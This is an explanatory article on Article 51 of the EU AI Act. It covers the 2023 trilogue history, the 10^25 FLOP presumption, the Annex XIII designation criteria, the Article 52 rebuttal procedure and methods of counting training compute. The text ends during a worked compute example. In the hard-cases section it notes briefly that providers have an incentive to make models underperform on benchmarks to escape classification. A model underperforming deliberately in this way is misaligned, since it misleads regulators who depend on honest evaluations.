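# Article 51 of the EU AI Act: classifying general-purpose AI models as posing systemic risk

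## What the classification does, and how it came out of the 2023 negotiations

Article 51 of the EU AI Act determines which general-purpose AI models belong to the stricter of the Act's two classes for such models, those "with systemic risk". The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems and their uses, but a separate chapter covers the models on which those systems run. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it. It is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

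### What a provider has to do

A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The provider must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

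A provider whose model is classified under Article 51 must also meet the duties of Article 55. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

Classifying a model as posing systemic risk also removes an exemption for open-source developers. A provider that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture and usage information under a free licence, without charging for the model, is otherwise exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that users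 can more easily remove safeguards from an openly released model, so its provider may have to assess and reduce the risks before release.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Basic terms

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many different systems. In the 2023 debate, most people called general-purpose models foundation models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on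 the Union market and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The Commission's examples include easier access to chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control over autonomous models.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Training a model takes an enormous number of these steps, and their total is its training compute. The abbreviation is also used for chip speed, in operations per second, but the Act uses it for the total. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) used the simplest method of estimation and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission has estimated that a training run at the threshold costs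 tens of millions of euros.

### From regulating uses to regulating models

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on models. It graded AI systems by intended use, with bans at the top, heavy requirements for high-risk uses and transparency rules for some others. Kutterer notes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up no more than 5% to 15% of applications. The proposal required suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate "as appropriate" with the firms that built systems on them. The drafters were thinking mostly of models trained for one task, such as classifying images.

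The Council, which represents the member states' governments under a presidency that rotates every six months, was the first to address the gap. Slovenia's presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI in 2021. France's presidency brought it back in 2022 by adding a title that extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems. The Council adopted its negotiating position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, and still tied these duties to high-risk uses. Kutterer points out that a provider could avoid the duties by excluding such uses in its terms.

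The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. Its June 2023 position added Article 28b, which, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, introduced the term "foundation model" into the legal text and set requirements for all such models whatever their risk category. Developers would have had to identify, with help from independent experts, the foreseeable risks their models posed to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, then reduce those risks and document any they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data.

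The two institutions then had to reconcile their texts in trilogues, closed negotiations that also include the Commission. Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a tiered scheme for the trilogue of 24 October 2023. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), an industry statement on the plan, describes three tiers, the first with transparency rules for all foundation models and the second with further requirements for very capable ones. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google particularly opposed the third tier, for "general purpose systems at scale", and warned that the thresholds under discussion "might not be the best proxies for measuring risk".

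Negotiators gave preliminary backing to stricter rules for the biggest models. Gulf News reported that they wanted to address concerns about models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups, and compared the plan with the Digital Services Act, the EU law that reserves its heaviest duties for the largest online platforms. In early November Spain added a plan for supervision. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes the plan as giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate providers and enforce certain duties on them. Days later the talks stalled because France, Germany and others had turned against the tiered rules.

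### The French, German and Italian non-paper

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint non-paper, an informal document that governments use to test reactions to a position. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) started from the premise that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". The three governments argued that the risks lie in what people do with AI systems. Rules for general-purpose systems could therefore fit the Act's risk-based design, but the governments opposed "un-tested norms" for the underlying models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

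The mandatory part was a model card, which every developer would have to publish. It would cover, for example, the model's number of parameters, intended use and known limits, along with the results of bias studies and security testing. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and companies would have a simple way to report a competitor's breaches. No sanctions would apply at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency commitments during an observation period and failed to correct the breaches, the EU could introduce sanctions after an impact assessment.

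The three governments also rejected "a two-tier approach for foundation models". The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports that they wanted the same rules for large and small providers, though the non-paper does not address provider size directly. An earlier idea would have bound only the major providers, mainly American ones. The governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less and leave them for competitors. This commercial argument for equal treatment is in some tension with the complaint that regulation burdens small firms most.

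Nearly every account of the episode features Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* documents what they did in public. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, argued against any regulation of "foundational technology" on a panel with the German economy minister, Robert Habeck. Habeck warned at the same event that smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha might struggle to comply. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for the digital economy, by then co-owned and advised Mistral. He helped organise an open letter from more than 150 executives against Parliament's text, and said in October that the Act could "kill" the company. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, and Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attribute the governments' position to pressure from such firms.

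The public record shows that lobbyists had access and that they and ministers made a shared argument. How much the lobbying changed minds remains unclear, since ministers also had industrial reasons of their own and gave them openly. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications and not technology "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology.

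Industry was also divided. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models (Stanford CRFM, 2023). A possible reason is that, according to Bareis, if a model's developer has no duties, the cost of compliance and the liability fall on the thousands of businesses and public agencies that build on the model.

An official in Parliament called the non-paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). On 28 November a group of AI experts published a letter to the German government, quoted by Bareis, warning that it would be "a historic failure" if the Act were weakened or lost over this question. The next day, ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Amnesty International's secretary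 general, Agnès Callamard, had urged the three governments not to bow to the industry's claims. Bareis himself objected to the word "mandatory", which he thought meant little without enforcement or sanctions. That is fair for the first phase of the plan, though the governments had left room for penalties later.

### The compromise and the December agreement

The Commission proposed a compromise text on 19 November. It kept two tiers, but TIME reported that it would have added only a non-binding code of conduct for the most powerful models. Officials expected the talks to centre on this text, which TIME called a setback for Parliament.

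Nine days later, the Spanish presidency sent member states a firmer draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). It already contained much of today's Article 51: the definition of high-impact capabilities, the presumption based on training compute, the provider's chance to rebut the classification, and a scientific panel of independent experts who can alert the Commission to a model. The draft made the duties to mitigate risk, report incidents and protect the model binding, and codes of practice became one way to show compliance with them.

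Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the model rules by 7 December and a political agreement on the whole Act on 8 December. Between the November draft and the deal, they lowered the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 and limited the duty to evaluate models, which had applied to every provider, to providers of systemic-risk models. The number of business users had been an automatic trigger for classification, and they made it one of the criteria for designation instead.

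| Text (2023) | Duties for every model | Extra duties for the upper class | How a model enters the upper class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's position, June | Risk mitigation and documentation; training-data summary for generative models | No upper class | – |
| Non-paper, 18 November | Model card and code of conduct, without sanctions at first | No upper class | – |
| Council presidency draft, 28 November | Evaluation, documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Above 10^26 FLOP, at least 10,000 business users, or an official decision |
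| Agreement, December | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Above 10^25 FLOP, or an official decision |

Kutterer thinks the deal took its substance largely from Parliament and its structure from the Council. Parliament got binding law for every general-purpose model, with a central supervisor, but gave up requiring risk mitigation for all of them. Parliament probably also won on how the rules are updated. The Council presidency had planned to insist that the Commission use implementing acts, which give member states more say, but had told member states that it might have to make concessions. Under the final text, the Commission changes the threshold by delegated act, to which Parliament can object.

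The Act regulates models in two tiers and backs the rules with fines, which France, Germany and Italy had opposed. They still got much of what they wanted for their own companies. The heavy duties apply only to models in the upper tier, which the Commission later described as the work of "a handful of companies", and developers of open-source models below that tier have lighter obligations.

Only timing and vocabulary suggest that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission later organised for these providers, descends from the non-paper. The non-paper offered a code in place of statutory duties, while the later code helps providers meet duties that bind them anyway. The EU also had other precedents, such as its 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation.

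### Where the figure 10^25 came from

Compute thresholds were already under discussion before the trilogues took them up. Kutterer quotes a July 2023 research paper on frontier AI that offered 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple cut-off for models that might prove dangerous. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, used the same figure. Clark (2024) compares the US and EU regimes in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. The order required American developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data, and to share their work on testing it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

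The Spanish draft of 28 November also used 10^26. By 7 December the figure was 10^25, according to a Euractiv report relayed in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). Kutterer reports that negotiators had discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26. According to these documents, the threshold was cut tenfold within nine days, but they do not explain why. In recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the legislators call compute one of the relevant approximations for capability and describe the threshold as "initial", but do not explain how they arrived at the number. The Commission says the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models, but does not explain how the number was derived either.

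A plausible explanation for choosing 10^25 FLOP over the American figure of 10^26 is that negotiators wanted the presumption to cover existing models. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP in December 2023, while the lower threshold could cover the leading models of the time. Kutterer assumed that GPT-4 would fall above it, and press coverage such as *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) presented the deal as a limit on OpenAI's most advanced model. This explanation remains an inference. The Commission's Joint Research Centre gave scientific support throughout the legislative process, but it began its internal study of the technical side of the model rules only after the December agreement. The threshold is unchanged, although *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026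 experts and governments had urged the Commission to update it.

### The legal status of the 2025 guidelines

The Act leaves many details of how to apply the classification unspecified, including how to count training compute. The Commission held a public consultation on such questions in April and May 2025. On 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply, it published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

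The guidelines set out how the European Commission interprets the Act and will enforce it, assessing each model case by case, but they do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider therefore does not break the law merely by counting its compute differently, but it can expect the AI Office to apply the Commission's method, and it may have to persuade the Court that the Commission is wrong.

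## The two routes into the class, and the ways out

A model enters the systemic-risk class either because it has high-impact capabilities or because the Commission designates it. Crossing the compute threshold is evidence of such capabilities, not a third route, and a provider may dispute that evidence. Official texts sometimes blur the difference. In the European Commission's *Recital 111*, a copy of that part of the Act's preamble, crossing the threshold leads to a presumption that a model has systemic risks, whereas under Article 51(2) it leads only to a presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities. A provider can therefore rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, without having to prove that the model is safe.

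### Article 51 clause by clause

Under paragraph 1(a), a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. Under paragraph 1(b), a model also belongs if the Commission decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a). The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel. In either case, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII.

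Under paragraph 2, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. There is no presumption that a model below that figure lacks them.

Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission judges when a change is necessary, and Article 51 sets no date for a review. Paragraph 3 also refers to thresholds in paragraph 1, although the article's only numerical threshold is in paragraph 2.

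This wording has not changed since 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended many other parts of the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows the consolidated text of that date, with no passage labelled as new or amended. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, hosts a copy of the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in which the list of amendments skips from Article 50 to Article 56. The regulation also does not change Annex XIII or the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk.

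The legislators restated Article 97, which governs delegated acts, and kept the Commission's powers over the threshold and Annex XIII. Those powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke them at any time or block a particular delegated act within three months, a period either can extend to six.

### A moving bar and a fixed number

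The capability test depends on two definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and requires a significant impact on the Union market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Article 3(64) measures high-impact capabilities against "the most advanced general-purpose AI models", which the Act does not define.

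The definitions therefore classify a model by how it compares with the best models, and no particular ability, such as skill at hacking, is enough by itself. On a strict reading, only a model level with the leaders would qualify. The plural "models" suggests a leading group, but the Act does not specify how large that group is or how far behind the leader a member may fall.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects the level of capability required for the class to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. But the threshold for the presumption stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it. As developers train larger models, some will cross that threshold while being far less capable than the most advanced models. The law will still presume that they have high-impact capabilities, and their providers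 will have to argue that they don't belong in the class.

A model can also match the capabilities of the most advanced models with less compute. Under Article 51(1)(a), it would belong to the class as soon as it had those capabilities, and Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify the Commission to the same condition. The European Commission reads the duty more narrowly and considers that, until a delegated act adds other thresholds or benchmarks, only compute triggers notification, through either the 10^25 figure or a separate figure for modified versions of models already in the class. On this reading, a very efficient model could legally belong to the class while its provider had no duty to report it, and the practical remedy is for the Commission to designate the model.

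Testing capabilities directly would require someone to decide how capable a model must be to count as among the most advanced. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, proposes how such a test might work. It takes the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. It then weights the benchmarks using principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few underlying dimensions. A model would have high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reached that of a reference model. A poor result on an individual benchmark would be enough to rule a model out, so weaker models would not need the full set of tests.

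Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model in their example, though newer models have long since surpassed it. They recommended updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. The Act leaves the choice of reference model open, and they left it to the enforcement authority as a matter of law, policy and risk that cannot be decided statistically.

### Designation and the criteria of Annex XIII

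Designation lets the Commission bring in a model that the compute threshold misses. It must take seven criteria into account, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its copy of Annex XIII:

- (a) the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training;
- (b) the quality or size of the dataset, measured for example in tokens, the word fragments that language models process;
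- (c) training compute, in FLOP or through substitutes such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text or images, the state of the art for each, and special types of data such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and other evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
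- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The first three criteria concern what went into a model, and the next two mostly what it can do. Only (f) and (g) concern how many people and firms use the model. The Annex doesn't weight the criteria or set a minimum number that a model must meet. According to Recital 111, the European Commission should make an "overall assessment". One criterion may still determine the result, since the Commission writes in its answers to frequently asked questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act.

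Under criterion (f), the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. This presumption settles only one of the seven criteria. The model does not enter the class, and its provider has nothing to notify, unless the Commission assesses the other criteria and decides to designate it. Readers often mistake the 10,000 figure for a second threshold, possibly because the presidency's negotiating draft of November 2023 used it as an automatic trigger.

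The Annex leaves several points about this number open. It contains no rule on whether a provider can rebut the presumption of reach. It refers to business users to whom the model "has been made available", which could include customers who have an account but never use it. If anyone can download a model's weights, there may be no register of users to count. Criterion (g), which covers end-users, gives no number.

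### The Article 52 procedure

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after its model meets the capability condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers can usually tell in advance, because they reserve chips and plan their budgets long before a large training run. The Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the total compute before the main run starts and, if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, to notify it within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking its actual and expected compute use for as long as the model exists.

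The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider reached it. The Act generally does not cover development work before a model reaches the market, but the European Commission treats notification as one of the duties that already apply at that stage.

A provider contesting the classification must submit its arguments with the notification. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The European Commission places the burden of producing evidence on the provider and expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and techniques, the tools it is expected to use, and how much text it can process at once.

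Arguments to rebut the presumption must "manifestly" call it into question. That word does not appear in Article 52, and it seems to set a stricter standard than the Act does. Rebuttal is even harder for a provider that notifies before training, because it has only forecasts to convince the Commission that its model will fall clearly short of the best models.

The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments and must give reasons. Before a rejection, the provider has a right to see its file and a right to be heard, which means that it receives a draft of the decision. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. This matters because the Commission takes the view in its guidelines that submitting arguments does not suspend the duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must meet them from the moment its model meets the condition, even if the Commission later agrees that the model does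 not belong in the class.

If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class. If it accepts them, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information the Commission relied on proves incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the same model later under Annex XIII.

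Article 52 lets the Commission designate a model in two ways, with different consequences. Under paragraph 4, the Commission applies the Annex XIII criteria, and the provider's duties begin when it is informed of the decision. Under paragraph 1, the Commission can designate a model that the provider should have notified but did not. The Commission considers that the duties in this case applied from the moment the model met the capability condition, so the provider may already have been in breach for months. It can also fine the provider for failing to notify. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

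A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under paragraph 4 no sooner than six months after the decision. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

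| How the model entered | When the extra duties begin | How the provider can contest this under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact capabilities, presumed from compute | When the model meets the condition | Arguments submitted with the notification |
| Designation after a missing notification, Article 52(1) | When the model met the condition, before the decision | No procedure |
| Designation under Annex XIII, Article 52(4) | When the Commission informs the provider | Request for reassessment after six months |

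The Commission must ensure that a list of the models in the class is published and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. Article 52 does not set a date for the first list or specify how much it must reveal about each model. The AI Office already distinguishes between the two classes in its supervision. Its requests for information of 24 August 2026 included additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

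### Hard cases

A company that trains a model with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and comply with the extra duties, but if the model scores poorly on the usual benchmarks, the company has a reasonable argument for leaving the class. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It considers both benchmark scores and how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the same scores would help less at 10^26 FLOP. It is unclear how far behind a model must be to leave the class. A provider that wants to leave also has a reason to let its model underperform on benchmarks, and Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed measures against this.

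A provider with a leading model might instead rely on its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and screening its answers. In its guidelines, the European Commission rejects this ground, whether the safeguards are in place or only planned, because the model still poses systemic risks that the provider must go on assessing and reducing. The safeguards count towards compliance with Article 55. Rejecting this ground is sensible, since a provider could otherwise use its safeguards to escape the duty to maintain them.

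It leaves little room for the exception in Article 52(2), whose wording covers models that have high-impact capabilities. The Commission acknowledges that such a model might present no systemic risk, but gives no example. It can also be hard to tell a safeguard from a characteristic of the model. A developer might remove dangerous biological texts from the training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. The Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on capabilities, so the developer could argue that the model lacks a capability. But the test compares models with the most advanced ones, and a model that matches them in everything except biology would probably still count as having high-impact capabilities.

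A small model with a very large number of users falls below the threshold, so its provider has nothing to notify and only designation can bring it into the class. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another external study for the research centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue that the Act permits reach as a criterion. They are concerned mainly with bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one political view, or repeats stereotypes, does little in any one conversation, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion, even if the model is not advanced. They accept that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but consider the milder harms almost certain to be happening already.

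The main legal obstacle to designating a small model for its reach is Article 3(65), under which a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which a small model does not have. However, Article 51(1)(b) covers models with equivalent capabilities or an equivalent "impact", and two of the seven criteria concern users. Recital 111 also names market reach as an alternative to capabilities, though a recital can only help to interpret the articles. The European Commission has written that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that developers build around a model to let it use tools or work in steps). Designation for reach therefore seems defensible, but a decision based on user numbers alone would be the easiest to challenge in court.

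The Commission would also need to know how many people use a model, which Article 52 does not require providers to report. Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, and propose that providers above a certain size report their monthly users.

The Act deals least well with a model that was once among the best and has since fallen behind. If high-impact capabilities are judged relative to the most advanced models, it no longer has them. Yet its provider can submit arguments against classification only with the notification, and can request reassessment only if the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4), and then only after six months. A model that entered the class because of its compute therefore has no express way out. Its provider could argue that the condition in Article 51(1)(a) has ceased to apply. The guidelines do not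 address this point, though they describe the duties to assess and reduce risk as lasting for a model's entire lifecycle.

A model that could help someone make a biological weapon when it was released can still do so after better models arrive, which is a reason to keep it in the class. But this argument relies on a fixed level of dangerous capability, and the definition does not. The Commission could let older models out of the class by raising the threshold, since the presumption would no longer apply to them. Article 51(3) has no transitional rule for models already in the class, and it does not specify whether they would leave automatically or only if their providers asked.

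## Which model counts, and how its training compute is measured

After the main training run, developers fine-tune their models, shrink them, merge their weights with those of other models and release the results under new names. To compare a model with the 10^25 threshold, a provider has to know which of this work counts as part of the model and which computation to include in the total. The Act contains little guidance on either question, and most of the answers come from the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

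### One pre-training run, one model

The European Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. If the provider then develops the model further, or has someone do so on its behalf, the result still counts as the same model, whether the work happens before or after release. A product marketed as a new model may therefore legally be the same model as an earlier one. The Commission acknowledges that determining this may require unpublished technical details.

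The Commission first considered a narrower concept, on which it consulted in April 2025. Under the EU AI Office's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a provider's modified version of its own model would have counted as a distinct model only if the modification used enough compute. The threshold was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for the duties that apply to every provider and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the Act's threshold, for the systemic-risk duties. The Commission dropped this test from the final version and has since explained that it is currently hard to distinguish reliably between changes that matter and changes that don't.

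Later training belongs to the same model, so its compute counts toward the same total. A model that finishes pre-training below 10^25 FLOP can therefore cross the threshold months later. Recital 111 refers to work done "prior to deployment", which could mean that training after the first release doesn't count. The Commission seems to read it more broadly, since it expects providers to track compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

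The broad concept also helps some providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025, because even a much more capable version they release now may still benefit from the transitional period that ends on 2 August 2027. In the April draft, the AI Office wrote that pre-training still made up the vast majority of the compute behind the most advanced models. If developers use more compute for later training, the original run becomes a weaker guide to the model people are using.

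### The lower line at 10^23 FLOP

Article 51 applies only to general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines without a numerical threshold. Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or produce images or video from text. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than other kinds of output do.

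The figure is based on recital 98, under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. To convert this into a compute threshold, the Commission looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The April draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its original examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the Commission also stopped calling the criterion a presumption.

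A model trained only to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP, meets the criterion but is not a general-purpose model, because it can do just one kind of task. The Commission reasons the same way about models that only generate music or sharpen images. The draft also gave a model trained only on code as a possible exception, but the final text omits that example, so developers of specialised coding models can't rely on it. A model that falls below the 10^23 FLOP criterion is still a general-purpose model if it can do a wide range of tasks well.

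A provider counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters toward the 10^23 threshold, but counts cumulative compute toward the 10^25 threshold, including some work outside the training runs.

### What goes into the cumulative total

Recital 111 defines cumulative compute as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should account for all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and an annex gives examples.

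| Compute spent on | Towards 10^25? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | Includes everything that directly updates parameters |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes | Includes samples the developer throws away |
| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | Applies to existing weights too |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No | Hard to tell apart from other public data |
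| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | Purely diagnostic |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Only the researchers learn from them |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | Even if the parent is an earlier form of the same model |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | These help to train the main model |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No | Repeats earlier work |

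Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model. The smaller model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the parent, but includes the compute used to run the parent to generate training data if the developer keeps that data private. The Commission gives no reason for excluding the parent's training, which may have used far more compute than the smaller model's.

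The annex doesn't mention the answers a model produces during reinforcement learning, in which a scoring method rewards its better attempts at tasks. The compute used to generate these answers probably counts under the general rule, because the model learns from them. The reasoning about discarded samples supports the same conclusion.

### Two ways of estimating

Providers may use any method of estimation, and the guidelines describe two. One starts from the hardware:

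C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed the developer achieves. In an invented example, 20,000 chips run for 60 days at 40% utilisation, each with a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. The total is about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

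The other method starts from the model itself. For large language models of the standard "dense" type, which use all their parameters for every token, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens used in training, counting repeats. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the text takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Generating text takes only about two because the parameters aren't adjusted.

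The two methods can agree closely. In its April draft, the EU AI Office tried both on a model with 1.1 billion parameters and got 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP from the parameters and 2.1 × 10^22 from the chips. The chip-based estimate depends on the assumed utilisation, though. For an image model, the Commission lowered that assumption from 56% in the draft to 50% in the final version, which reduced its estimate from 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to about 10^23.

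The second formula is unreliable for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose such a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP if P is the total number of parameters and 3.6 × 10^24 if P is the number of active ones, which is much closer to the work done. The April draft defined P as the active parameters. The final text defines it as the total but restricts the formula to dense models, so the provider of a mixture-of-experts model has to count the operations in each pass or use the hardware method.

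The Commission's test for when a dense model is "large" enough for the formula also seems to contain a mistake. The test compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the number of tokens the model can take in at once, and every modern language model passes easily. The standard derivation instead compares the width of the network's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters, with that twelfth. A developer that trains on very long texts could therefore pass the Commission's test and still underestimate its compute.

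Erben and colleagues cover both methods in their study for the Commission's research centre. They also discuss how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and to verify training runs, especially those that developers don't declare.

### Worked cases around the threshold

These models are invented. A dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

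This is more than three times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data would take 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, which is below the threshold, so its provider would have nothing to notify.

Now suppose that some of the smaller model's training data came from another of the developer's models, which has 100 billion parameters. That model wrote 20 trillion tokens of candidate text, which the developer filtered and kept private. At two operations per parameter per token, the writing took

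2 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

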